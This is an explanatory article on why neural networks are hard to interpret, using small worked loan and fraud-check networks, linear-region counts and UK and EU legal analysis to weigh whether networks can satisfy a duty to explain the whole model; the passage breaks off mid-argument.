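# Why neural networks are hard to interpret, and whether they can meet a requirement to explain the whole model

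## Neural networks, explanations and explanation requirements

An artificial neural network is a computer model that turns a set of numbers into an output by passing them through layers of simple arithmetic. People choose the task and collect past cases, but a learning algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs fit those cases. Organisations use neural networks and other models in credit scoring, insurance, health care and criminal justice. According to *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021), many institutions hesitate to adopt such models because the outputs are often hard to explain in terms a person can follow.

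Such a model is usually called a black box. *Interpretable machine learning* (2020) records two uses of the term, one for a system too complex to follow and one for a system whose owner conceals how it works, for instance to protect a commercial product. Publishing the model ends the concealment but does not reduce the complexity, which is the subject of the dispute over explaining networks. Below, "black box" means a model whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings they cannot follow, even with every number in it disclosed.

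### From a linear model to a network

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on two input variables, that is, two items of information given to the model (many sources call them "features"): income and length of employment. The simplest model for the job is a linear one. It multiplies each input variable by a fixed number, called a weight, and adds up the results together with a constant. XMLX, a teaching site on explainable machine learning, gives this example:

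score = −1.81 + 0.54x₁ + 0.34x₂

Suppose x₁ is income in units of €50,000, x₂ is the number of years in the applicant's current job, and the bank lends whenever the score is zero or more. An applicant who earns €75,000 and started the job a year ago scores −1.81 + 0.81 + 0.34 = −0.66, so the bank refuses the loan.

The formula fully describes how the model works. Each additional year of employment adds 0.34 to the score for every applicant, whatever their income. With three years in the job, this applicant would have scored just above the threshold. Anyone who earns more than about €168,000 gets the loan even with no time in the job. The weights also show which input variable matters more, but *Legal requirements on explainability in machine learning* (Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues, 2020) points out that this comparison only works once the variables are on the same scale.

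Real relationships are seldom so regular. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of loans, where a rise in income from nothing to 50,000 probably increases the chance of repayment more than a rise from 1 million to 1.05 million. This is non-linearity, meaning that the same change in an input variable changes the output by different amounts at different points. A modeller can handle this case by using the logarithm of income in the linear model. No such fix works for photographs, because whether a brighter pixel makes a picture more likely to show a dog depends on the pixels around it. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input variable depends on the value of another. Nobody knows how to work out the right combinations of pixels by hand, so engineers use a learning algorithm to find them.

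A neural network makes room for those combinations by placing a layer of intermediate sums, the hidden units, between the inputs and the output. With n input variables and m hidden units, the formula for one hidden layer is:

hⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ₁x₁ + wⱼ₂x₂ + … + wⱼₙxₙ + bⱼ), for each hidden unit j from 1 to m

output = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₘhₘ + c

The w's and v's are weights, and the b's and c are constants. Each hidden unit is a small linear model followed by an activation function, a fixed operation applied to the sum. The most common one is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so ReLU(a) = max(0, a). Deeper networks feed the hidden units' outputs into a second layer of the same kind, and so on.

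A network with two hidden units is small enough to work through on paper. Take the same two input variables and the same rule that the bank lends at zero or above:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 2)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 5)

score = h₁ − 0.5h₂ − 1

For the applicant with €75,000 and one year in the job, both hidden units are zero, the score is −1, and the bank again refuses. A second year would raise this applicant's score by 0.5, but a seventh would add nothing, because by then the second hidden unit cancels what the first one adds. For an applicant earning €25,000, even the second year would add nothing. The effect of another year now depends on the applicant's income and the years already worked, so no single weight represents it.

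All of this comes from ReLU. Without it, the three lines reduce to score = x₁ − 0.5, a linear model in which employment happens to play no part. Dive into Deep Learning proves that any number of layers without an activation function is equivalent to a single linear model.

A few minutes of algebra are enough to work out this small network's entire rule, so it is not a black box. It refuses everyone who earns less than €25,000 and accepts everyone who earns €150,000 or more. Between those incomes, the required length of employment falls evenly from five years to none. A hidden layer and ReLU are therefore not enough to make a network hard to interpret. The difficulty has to do with the growing number of inputs and units. The network in the textbook's diagram, with four inputs, five hidden units and three outputs, already has 43 weights and constants, and networks in practical use have from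 thousands to many billions.

### Interpretable models, and explanations of the others

A model is interpretable if its intended reader can understand it from its own form. The linear loan model is interpretable, and so is a small decision tree, which is a short chain of yes-or-no questions ending in a decision. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote guidance with the Alan Turing Institute that rates types of algorithm by interpretability. The table in the ICO's *Algorithmic techniques* gives linear regression a high rating.

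A model's size affects how interpretable it is, as does its type. Bibal and colleagues observe that a person can hardly take in thousands of weights, even when each one is simple. They add that interpretability still lacks a formal definition, partly because it varies with the reader's expertise. A credit applicant, for example, may make no sense of a scoring formula that a credit analyst understands at a glance.

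When a model is not interpretable, people have to rely on a separate explanation of it. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya et al., 2024), a study by computer scientists and lawyers, divides such explanations into local and global ones, also using a loan as its example. A local explanation accounts for one output, such as "refused because of short employment". It can also be counterfactual, stating which change in the inputs would have changed the decision, such as "with three years in your job, you would have received the loan". A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all its inputs. "Applicants who earn €150,000 or more are accepted" is part of one, and the rule worked out above for the two-unit network is a complete one.

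A local explanation can be true and still mislead anyone who generalises from it. Short employment decided the case of the applicant on €75,000, but someone on €20,000 who has also worked for one year would be refused however long they stayed in the job, because the network refuses everyone at that income. Reasoning from the whole model to a single case is much safer, since, as Carrillo and colleagues note, anyone who understands a model globally can explain any single prediction. They also describe working up from single cases to groups of similar cases and then to the whole model, but they consider global understanding hard to achieve for very complex models. They report that global methods commonly pursue a less demanding goal, which is to understand the model module by module.

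Explanations of either kind can be wrong about the model. Fidelity, which Fresz and colleagues call correctness, measures how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Suppose the bank sums up its two-unit network as "we lend to anyone with at least three years in the job". That rule is a surrogate model, a simple model meant to reproduce the outputs of a more complicated one. It matches the network's decision for the applicant on €75,000, but not for a new recruit on €200,000, whom the network accepts, or for someone with ten years' service on €20,000, whom the network refuses. If the rule and the network agree on 90 of every 100 applicants, the rule's fidelity is 90 per cent.

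An explanation can have high fidelity even if the model's decisions are bad, and a faithful explanation may strike every banker as odd. An explanation that sounds plausible but does not match the model is more worrying. Fresz and colleagues warn that it can make people rely on the model too much and can obstruct proper scrutiny of it. The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* therefore tells organisations that use explanation tools on a black box to make sure the tools represent the system's behaviour reliably and accurately. An explanation can also be correct but incomplete, for example if it gives "short employment" as a reason for the refusal but leaves out that income counted too.

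### Who may demand an explanation, and why

An explanation requirement is a legal or supervisory duty to make an automated decision, or the model behind it, understandable to a given audience. What has to be explained depends on that audience. The possible audiences listed in the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* are the people affected, the staff who have to pass the reasons on to them, and auditors or external reviewers. The ICO expects the level of detail to differ between these groups.

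The person affected usually wants the reasons for one decision. An applicant who learns that a short time in employment was the obstacle can wait and apply again. If the reasoning looks flawed, the applicant can use the same information to draft a complaint. Bibal and colleagues add that a bank's customer can go to another bank with more favourable criteria, but a citizen dealing with a public authority does not have that option. They say the first of two purposes of explanation duties is to let people understand a decision and act on it.

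The second purpose of duties to explain is to check that decisions are lawful. A judge hearing the applicant's complaint can't tell whether the bank used a forbidden criterion, such as race or gender, without knowing which criteria it applied. On this argument, the duties may have some effect even when nobody complains, because a lender that must disclose its criteria will find it harder to hide unlawful ones.

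Supervisors and safety assessors tend to look beyond individual decisions. The ACPR (2020), which supervises French banks and insurers, suggested that audits of AI systems in finance should combine two approaches. In the first, auditors analyse the source code and the data. In the second, they use explanations of individual decisions or of the algorithm's overall behaviour, and test the system from outside by comparing it with a rival model and running it on data they have selected. For product safety, developers and operators of a system that could injure someone need to find its defects and, if possible, rule out that any remain. Fresz and colleagues regard a correct global explanation as the ideal way to do this, but unrealistic for some uses at present.

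The loan case shows why an explanation can meet one kind of demand and not the other. A letter that names short employment may be all the applicant needs. But a supervisor cannot learn from it whether the bank would have given the same answer to a man and a woman with identical incomes and careers, or whether the model behaves sensibly for kinds of applicant who have not yet applied. A whole-model requirement is a legal or supervisory demand that addresses this wider concern by obliging the bank to make the model itself understandable, not only one of its decisions. Bibal and colleagues sort the duties of private firms into four levels, of which this is the most demanding.

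### The disputed claim

The argument that ordinary neural networks cannot meet such a requirement has two steps. First, a trained network of realistic size combines so many input variables, in such non-linear and interacting ways, that no person can understand it as a whole. Carrillo and colleagues describe the mechanism in much these terms, and the UK guidance gives networks a very low rating for the same reasons. Second, if the law requires the whole model to be understandable, anyone who uses such a network breaks the law and must use an interpretable model instead.

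A critic can accept the first step and reject the second, for example by arguing that the law does not require full understanding. It is harder to accept the second step while rejecting the first, because the second depends on the first.

There are four main views on whether neural networks can meet a requirement to explain the whole model. The first is that ordinary networks are too opaque to meet it. The second is that an approximate explanation of the whole network is enough if its fidelity is high. The third is that researchers can work out how a network operates by examining its internal parts, so its opacity reflects a temporary lack of knowledge. The fourth is that duties to explain should apply to single decisions, and that tests rather than explanations should show that the model as a whole behaves acceptably.

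Which of them is right depends on three questions. The mathematical and empirical question is whether an explanation of a whole network can be both correct and short enough to understand. The legal question is what current laws require, and of whom. The practical question is whether an interpretable model could do the network's job about as well. If it could, the network's users would lose little under a strict requirement.

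## The view that non-linearity and many inputs make networks unreadable

### The UK regulator's ratings

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence, rate the interpretability of neural networks as very low in their table of algorithm types. They attribute this to "curviness (extreme non-linearity)" and to high dimensionality, which means that a network takes in a great many input variables at once. They call networks "the epitome of 'black box' techniques" and advise organisations to add secondary explanation tools where appropriate.

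The ICO rates linear regression as highly interpretable because each input variable moves the output at a constant rate and in one direction, although the model becomes harder to interpret as the number of variables grows. It also rates decision trees highly, provided they are small enough for a reader to follow from end to end. It sees one advantage in trees over linear regression, which is that they can represent non-linearity and interactions and remain interpretable. It gives a low rating to support vector machines, which sort cases into two classes by finding the widest possible gap between them, usually after a mathematical transformation of the inputs. Random forests, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, sometimes thousands, can be as hard to interpret as neural networks.

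Non-linearity and many inputs do not explain very well why random forests are hard to interpret. No single tree contains a curve, and anyone can follow a small tree. The ICO attributes the forests' low interpretability rating to their size and to the way they are grown, on random subsets of the data and the variables. A forest may contain a great many trees, each with hundreds or thousands of nodes. A model can therefore be unreadable because it has so many parts, even when each part is simple.

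Despite these ratings, the ICO does not rule out networks. In its advice on choosing a model, it accepts that the most effective methods for classifying images, recognising speech or spotting anomalies in video are likely to be opaque, because such systems can have hundreds of thousands or millions of dimensions. For data about people's social characteristics or behaviour, it tells organisations to prefer an interpretable model and avoid black boxes. If they still choose a black box, they should first weigh the risks and have tools that can give the people affected meaningful information about the reasons for a result. The ICO warns that these tools are often "imperfect approximations" and that relying on them too heavily may mislead.

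The table is several years old. The ICO and The Alan Turing Institute (2020) had published an edition of the guidance by 20 May 2020, five years before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed UK data protection law. After the Act passed, the regulator put all of the guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, under review, but there is no sign that it has revised the text. The ICO's *Technology* page, an undated list of guidance in development, does not include it. Meanwhile, the ICO (2026) consulted from 31 March to 29 May on separate draft guidance about automated decision-making. Regulations in force since 12 May also require the regulator to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to a law firm's briefing, Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still described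 the regulator's guidance on these subjects as forthcoming. By then a new Information Commission had replaced the ICO, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *UK Report November 2026* (2026).

### A network in which no input has a fixed effect

The damage that non-linearity does is easiest to see in a network small enough to calculate by hand. Suppose an online shop uses a network to pick out orders for a fraud check. The input x₁ is 1 if the billing address is abroad and 0 if it is not, and x₂ gives the same information about the delivery address. The network has two hidden units:

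h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

The shop checks an order when y is 1. Only four kinds of order are possible:

| Billing abroad (x₁) | Delivery abroad (x₂) | h₁ | h₂ | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A foreign billing address raises the output from 0 to 1 if the goods stay in the country, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if they go abroad. The sentence "a foreign billing address counts in favour of a check" is therefore wrong for half of the cases, where the address counts against a check. The average effect of the billing address across the four cases is zero, so it would look irrelevant in a list of average effects, even though changing it changes the decision on every order.

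No linear model can make the same four decisions. Suppose a linear model gave each order the score ax₁ + bx₂ + c and required a check for scores of t or more. The two orders with one foreign address must be checked, so a + c ≥ t and b + c ≥ t, which add up to a + b + 2c ≥ 2t. The other two must not be checked, so c < t and a + b + c < t, which add up to a + b + 2c < 2t. These two results contradict each other. The interaction therefore comes from the task rather than the network, and any accurate model has to contain it in some form.

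The loan network of the previous section is a milder case. Another year of employment has no fixed weight there either, but it never lowers the score of anyone whose income is not negative. The ICO calls this property monotonicity and reports that many heavily regulated sectors want it because it fits reasonable expectations of how a criterion should apply. Monotonicity makes it possible to tell every applicant that more years in the job never count against them, whereas no similar statement is true of either address in the fraud network.

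Even so, "Check every order with exactly one foreign address" describes the fraud network completely, so it is not a black box. A decision tree could do the same job by asking about the billing address and then the delivery address, which is the advantage the ICO sees in trees. To describe an interaction between two inputs, a reader only has to mention both in one sentence. If non-linearity and many inputs do make networks unreadable, the difficulty must arise as networks grow.

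### How many formulas a network contains

Each hidden unit in a ReLU network is either on, when it outputs the weighted sum of its inputs, or off, when it outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the whole network is one linear formula. A linear region is a part of the input space where no unit switches.

If the fraud network's inputs could take any value, it would have three linear regions. The output is 0 where x₁ + x₂ is negative, x₁ + x₂ where the sum is between 0 and 1, and 2 − x₁ − x₂ where it is above 1, so the billing address has a weight of 0, +1 and −1 in the three regions respectively. The loan network has four regions. Its score is −1 with both units off, x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3 with only the first unit on, and x₁ − 0.5 with both on. The fourth region covers only negative incomes, so no applicant falls into it.

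Listing a ReLU network's regions, with the linear formula that applies in each, therefore always gives a correct global explanation. The difficulty is the length of the list. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs, and these lines divide the plane into regions. A tenth line can cross all nine earlier lines, which cuts it into ten pieces, and each piece splits one existing region in two. The tenth line therefore adds at most ten regions, the ninth at most nine, and so on. The plane starts as one region, so ten hidden units give at most 1 + 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 56 regions.

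For n hidden units and d inputs, with n at least as large as d, the general formula is:

maximum number of linear regions = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n. With 50 hidden units, the maximum grows with the number of inputs as follows:

| Input variables | Linear regions with 50 hidden units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51 |
| 2 | 1,276 |
| 3 | 20,876 |
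| 5 | 2,369,936 |
| 10 | 13,432,735,556 |
| 50 | about 1.1 quadrillion |

A person reading one formula per second would need more than 420 years to get through the network with ten inputs, which is tiny by current standards. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) points out that a network with one hidden layer and random weights has exactly the maximum number of regions. The fraud network has three regions instead of four only because its two boundaries are parallel.

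### Trained networks have fewer regions than theory allows

Adding layers could in principle make the problem far worse, because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Each unit in the second layer can cut every region the first layer produced, and each unit in the third can cut all of those. A known construction produces a zigzag line with 2ᵏ teeth from only 3k + 4 units, so 64 units can produce more than a million teeth. Some accounts of what makes deep networks powerful rest on examples like this.

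The example is fragile. When Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added a little random noise to the weights of the zigzag network, most of its teeth disappeared. They then counted regions in ordinary networks during training on MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. All the networks learned to recognise the digits with between 95 and 98 per cent accuracy. Counting every region in 784 dimensions is infeasible, so they drew straight lines through the input space, each passing through a training image, and counted exactly how many regions each line crossed. Before training, this number was close to the number of hidden units. It fell slightly early in training, then recovered, and stayed close to its initial value throughout.

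In their other paper, Hanin and Rolnick counted regions across whole planes. One of their networks had two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 units each. Thirty-two lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces, and each of the next two layers can cut every existing piece into at most 529, so the theoretical maximum is about 148 million regions. The network started with about 4,608, roughly as many as a single layer of 96 units would have. Hanin and Rolnick then trained it to memorise random labels for random points, a task in which having many regions helps. The count rose only to a small multiple of its starting value.

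Later work suggests the same. The survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) notes that shallow networks even had slightly more regions than deep ones in some of these experiments. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites two other studies. In one, the density of regions fell during the training of networks that learn by trial and error. The other found that the regions near a network's training data tend to be relatively simple.

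These findings weaken the argument from depth, because by this measure a network with ten layers is not exponentially more complicated than a one-layer network with the same number of units. They weaken the argument from the number of inputs much less. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem limits the average number of regions per unit of volume to (TN)ᵈ/d!, where N is the number of hidden units, T is a constant that depends on the network's weights, and the exponent d is the number of inputs. Lines and planes have only one and two dimensions, so counts along them stay modest however many regions the full space has. A single layer of 96 units that takes all 784 pixels of a digit as input has 2⁹⁶ regions, or about 8 × 10²⁸, because with more inputs than units, every combination of units being on or off occurs somewhere.

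Most of those regions contain nothing that looks like a digit, just as the loan network's fourth region contains no applicants. A bank or a hospital cares about the far smaller number of regions where real cases fall.

Counting regions also exaggerates the difficulty because it measures the length of only one kind of description, a list of linear formulas, and a shorter description of the same network may exist. A network with one input and 1,000 hidden units can have 1,001 regions and still trace a smooth curve that a banker could understand at a glance, because each formula differs so little from its neighbours. A later section covers theorems about when a shorter description exists and how much computing it takes to find one. The region count alone shows only that nobody can read a realistic network by going through its formulas one at a time.

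### How many combinations of inputs there are

Another way to measure the effect of many inputs is to count the interactions between them that a reader might have to know about. The fraud network has two inputs, so it has one pair. A credit model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A small digit image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs and about 80 million groups of three. With 1,000 inputs, there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

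One chart can show how the output varies with two inputs, with an input along each axis and colour for the output. An analyst who looked at one such chart every minute, day and night, would need 347 days to see all the pairs among 1,000 inputs. Seeing all the groups of three would take more than 300 years, even if one chart were enough for each group.

A single hidden unit can create a high-order interaction. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are each 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) outputs 1 when all three are 1 and 0 otherwise, so changing one input affects the output only when the other two are both 1. With 1,000 inputs and 999 in place of 2, one unit makes all 1,000 interact. Hidden units in an ordinary network add up many inputs before applying ReLU to the total, so the design normally produces interactions of this sort.

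The same example exposes a weakness in the argument, because "All 1,000 conditions hold" is a short, clear sentence that describes an interaction among 1,000 inputs. The figures above count possible interactions, but a given network may depend on only a few of them, or on many that follow one simple pattern. A computer can quickly test half a million pairs and list the ten strongest. That list is an approximation, and its value depends on how much the remaining pairs and larger groups contribute. A single hidden unit may also respond to several unrelated patterns, so the reader cannot assume that each unit stands for only one.

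A network with many possible interactions may still be understandable, but nobody can establish that by inspection. To say that a model with 1,000 inputs contains no important interaction between, for example, postcode and age, someone has to check for it, and the number of possible interactions to check grows much faster than the number of inputs.

### Curves without interactions, and long lists without curves

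The ICO names non-linearity and the number of inputs together, but either one alone is manageable. Generalised additive models are the best evidence on non-linearity. A model of this type replaces each weight in a linear formula with a curve:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Each curve can bend as much as the data require. A lender could let the score rise steeply with income up to €50,000, level off, and then dip at €90,000. Anyone can print the curve for income, read off its height for a given applicant, do the same for the other inputs and add up the results. The ICO therefore gives these models a good rating for interpretability, even though they are non-linear.

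In a linear model with thousands of inputs, a reader can look up any one weight and know what it does but, as Bibal and colleagues observed, can hardly take in all of them. For the same reason, Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, disputes the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep networks are not. In his view a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact network.

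Lipton adds that even a single weight is easy to misread, because it depends on which other inputs the modeller has included. In a model of flu risk, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The weight describes the model correctly in both cases, but a reader may draw the wrong conclusion about vaccination from it.

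Lasso, a form of regression, can shorten a long linear model by setting many weights to exactly zero, which leaves fewer inputs to read. The ICO rates this method highly. A reader can also put the inputs on the same scale, sort the weights by size and concentrate on the largest.

Plotting a curve and reading a list of weights both work only if a reader can consider one input at a time, and interactions between inputs prevent this. To plot the effect of one input in a network with 1,000 inputs, an analyst has to fix the other 999 at some values, and the curve may look different for other values. Even if each of those 999 could only be yes or no, there would be 2⁹⁹⁹ settings to choose from, a number with 301 digits. Sorting the inputs by importance fails too, since an input can matter a great deal in one part of the input space and not at all in another. In the fraud network, which is the extreme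 case, a decisive input has an average effect of zero.

"Curviness" is therefore a slightly misleading name for the problem, which comes mainly from interactions between inputs. A model with 1,000 sharply curved but separate effects would be tedious to read, because it would take 1,000 graphs, but each graph would be true for every case. A network with gentle curves and many interactions has no such set of graphs. Having many inputs makes a model harder to read mostly by multiplying the possible interactions. The ICO comes close to this point in its advice on regression models, where it lists having few inputs and few interactions between them as a condition of interpretability. It also observes that people generally reason by connecting only a few variables at a time.

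### What the "black box" label means

Engineers used the term "black box" for devices they knew only by their inputs and outputs long before anyone applied it to machine learning. By the 1990s, a standard complaint about neural networks was that they were black boxes. José Benítez, Juan Castro and Ignacio Requena answered it in *Are Artificial Neural Networks Black Boxes?* (1997) by proving that any network in a certain class is equivalent to a set of if-then rules with graded conditions. The proof shows that such a network can be translated into rules, but not that the rules will be short, and a rule that mentions every input is no easier to read than the weights it came from.

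The label is still in use. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes AI systems as opaque, "the so-called 'black box'", because it is not clear why they produce their results. The committee adds that people often do not know that an AI system is affecting them. A notice could tell them so, but it would not explain why the system reached its result.

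In *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell argued that people mean three different things when they call an algorithm opaque. A company or a state may keep it secret, most people may lack the technical skill to read it, or the way it calculates may not match the way humans reason, so that even a skilled person with full access cannot say what the calculation means. One of her examples of the third kind is a network that recognises handwritten digits. Its hidden units do not divide the task into parts a person would recognise, such as detecting strokes and loops.

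Each kind of opacity needs a different remedy. If a bank published every weight in its credit network, the network would no longer be secret, but an applicant without mathematical training still would not understand it. The applicant could hire an expert, and better education would help in the long run, but the expert would then face thousands or billions of numbers that do not correspond to reasons. The claim that networks are unreadable concerns only this last problem, so a lender cannot use it to justify withholding a model as a trade secret, and disclosing the whole model would not refute it.

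Lipton suggests testing for the mismatch by asking whether a person could take the inputs and the model's numbers and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. He calls this simulatability, and it is his strictest sense of transparency. The linear loan model and the two small networks above pass easily. A digit-recognition network with 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units and ten outputs has 27,456 weights, and each prediction requires one multiplication per weight. At ten seconds per multiplication on a pocket calculator, one image would take about 76 hours. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but he argues that the limits of human thought restrict disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. Networks with billions of weights are well outside that range.

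This test can give different results for a single prediction and for the whole model. A decision tree with 20 questions on every path can have more than a million end points. A clerk can work out one applicant's result in a few minutes, but nobody can survey the whole tree. Lipton therefore distinguishes the total size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A supervisor who wants to know how the model treats everyone has to judge it by its total size.

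Passing the test may not be enough for understanding. Someone who did all 27,456 multiplications correctly would get the answer "seven" without learning why the image is a seven. Lipton has a separate criterion, decomposability, which requires every input, number and calculation to have its own intuitive meaning. A decision-tree branch that tests whether blood pressure is above 150 meets it. Linear models can fail it, because they often need elaborately constructed inputs to match a network's accuracy. A network can work from raw inputs that people recognise, such as pixels or words, so it may be easier to understand in that respect.

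Researchers still sort models by these criteria. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares interpretable models, classes decision trees as simulatable only because it limits their depth. It classes additive models as decomposable because a reader can study their curves one by one. In both cases the classification depends on how the modeller built the model as well as on its type.

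A large network fails Lipton's test, but so do a random forest, a tree with a million end points and a linear formula with 5,000 inputs, while a network with two hidden units passes. This is a problem for anyone who wants to turn the ICO's ratings into a rule, because a bank could replace its large network with one of the other models that fail. It would then be using a different type of algorithm, but its supervisor still wouldn't have a model that anyone can understand as a whole.

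## The view that a whole-model requirement rules networks out

A firm that uses a model nobody can read breaks the law only if it has a duty that such a model cannot satisfy. Bibal and colleagues looked for one in European law and sorted the explanations that private firms owe into four levels: the main input variables, all the input variables used in a decision, the way those variables combined in that decision, and the whole model. A network's user can supply a good deal at the first three levels, so the case for ruling networks out depends on the fourth.

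### What a network's user can supply about inputs and decisions

The least demanding duty is to name the main input variables. Online marketplaces in the EU, for example, must tell consumers which parameters mainly determine how offers are ranked, and how much each one matters. An analyst can find this out for any model without looking inside it. The analyst shuffles the values of one input variable among the cases, runs the model again and measures how much its error grows.

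The method works even on the fraud network of the previous section. If the four kinds of order are equally common, shuffling the billing addresses changes the address on about half of the orders. Every change reverses the network's decision, so the error rises from zero to about 50 per cent. Shuffling the delivery addresses has the same effect. The analyst can truthfully report that both inputs matter, and matter equally, even though each has an average effect of zero. The result does not show that the network looks for exactly one foreign address, but a duty at this level does not require that detail. Bibal and colleagues note that the method is less useful for photographs, because a ranking of pixels means little to anyone.

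A stricter duty is to list every input variable used in a particular decision, which lets a court check that no forbidden criterion was used. In a decision tree, these are the variables on the path the case followed. For a network, Bibal and colleagues again suggest changing the inputs and watching the output, and they see the length of the list as the main difficulty.

A further difficulty, which they do not discuss, is that changing inputs one at a time can fail to show which ones a unit uses. The hidden unit from the previous section outputs 1 only when all three of its inputs are 1. When all three are 0, changing any one of them leaves the output at 0, so an analyst who tested them one at a time would conclude that the unit uses none of them. Listing every input with a non-zero weight avoids this mistake, but in an ordinary network that usually means listing all of them.

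At the third level, the firm must show how the inputs combined to produce the decision. A common tool, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), runs the black box on similar cases and fits a simple model, often a linear one, to the results. Bibal and colleagues say that it gives "clues" about the decision. For a ReLU network, an analyst can calculate the exact linear formula that applies in the region where the case falls. For example, if an applicant to the bank's two-unit loan network earns €75,000 and has two years in the job, the formula is x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3. This gives a score of −0.5, and one more year in the job would bring it to the threshold of zero. With thousands of inputs the formula becomes very long, and it may stop applying after a small change in the case, but it is correct for this decision.

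### Why local explanations run out at the whole model

The loan formula can give the wrong result for other applicants. For someone who earns €20,000 and has six years in the job, it gives a score of 0.4, which means a loan, but the network gives −0.1, which means a refusal. The fourth level requires an explanation that covers every applicant. Bibal and colleagues therefore hold that local explanations "cannot suffice" there, and that such a requirement would restrict firms to interpretable models.

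A firm could explain the whole of a small decision tree by handing over all the local explanations together, because the paths add up to the tree. This wouldn't work for a ReLU network of realistic size, because the list of local formulas would be far too long for anyone to read.

Bibal, Lognoul and colleagues (2020) put the conclusion more bluntly in *Impact of Legal Requirements on Explainability in Machine Learning*, a short version of the same study. They write that "only interpretable models can be used" at this level, since people cannot, by definition, understand a black box such as a neural network. As stated, this is close to circular. If "black box" means a model that people cannot understand, then no black box satisfies a duty to make the model understandable. The substantial claim is that neural networks are black boxes, which holds for large ones but not for the two-unit loan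 network. A policy paper by the same four researchers, *Explaining the Black Box* (de Streel, Bibal and colleagues, 2020), describes the fourth level as complete knowledge of the full model and says that only some interpretable models can reach it.

*False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) strengthens the argument by observing that a complete explanation could itself serve as an efficient and interpretable model with equivalent performance. If a firm's explanation of its network is incomplete, the firm has not explained the whole model, so the duty bars it from using the network. If the explanation is complete and a person can follow it, the firm could use the explanation instead and would no longer need the network. Bibal and colleagues also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that firms should use interpretable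 models for high-stakes decisions and that the loss of accuracy can be marginal.

The dilemma doesn't fully rule out networks, because a firm that has found an exact and readable equivalent can comply by giving it to the supervisor while keeping the network running. The firm may also have needed the network to discover the equivalent. But firms rarely have such an equivalent for the large networks in use today.

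### Fields of law that look at the decision, and fields that look at the model

Whether a firm reaches the fourth level depends on the field of law. Fresz and colleagues examined what an explanation would have to achieve in company law, data protection, product safety and product liability.

Under company law, directors who rely on a model's advice may have to compensate the company if the decision turns out badly. Germany's Federal Court of Justice set the standard for relying on human advisers in its ISION judgment of 2011. The director must choose an independent and qualified expert, fully disclose the company's circumstances to that expert, and check the advice for plausibility. Some lawyers think a director can check a model's output for plausibility without an explanation, by comparing it with market knowledge and experience. Fresz and colleagues disagree, arguing that the director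 must examine the advice itself for wrong assumptions, missing information and contradictions, which requires some account of how the model arrived at it. Because the director is checking one recommendation, a local explanation should be enough.

They reach a similar result for data protection, where the person affected wants to contest a decision or obtain a different one. They think a counterfactual explanation alone reveals too little for that, so they would add a measure of how much each input contributed.

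Product safety and product liability concern the whole model, because a defect could be anywhere in it. A global explanation that describes the model inaccurately could miss a defect that injures someone. Fresz and colleagues know of no global explanation method for black boxes that is both correct and feasible to compute. They conclude that only white-box models, their term for interpretable ones, provide correct global explanations. If no white-box model can do the job, they recommend documentation together with several methods for explaining the model, its decisions and its data.

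Because of that fallback, Fresz and colleagues can accept most of the technical case against networks without concluding that the law forbids them. Under the EU's product safety rules, as they describe them, a manufacturer must take the measures that are objectively necessary and reasonable, but does not have to reach absolute certainty. They allow that sufficient testing and documentation might make explanations unnecessary. Local explanations also have a use under these rules that they lack at Bibal and colleagues' fourth level. A single one can expose a defect, such as a protected characteristic influencing a decision, although a firm could not realistically collect enough of them to prove that the model has no defects.

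### Four conditions for failure

The argument against networks therefore needs four things to be true at once:

- The duty concerns the model, and not only single decisions.
- The account of the model must be correct on every input.
- The person who receives the account must be able to follow it.
- Nobody knows a simpler model that gives the same outputs.

When all four hold, a firm with an ordinary network cannot comply, because the only exact account it has is the network itself, which the reader cannot follow. The same is true of a firm with a huge random forest.

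Suppose a bank uses a credit network with 1,000 inputs. If a supervisor asks only why it refused individual applicants, the bank can calculate the formula that applied to each applicant, or state which change would have led to a loan.

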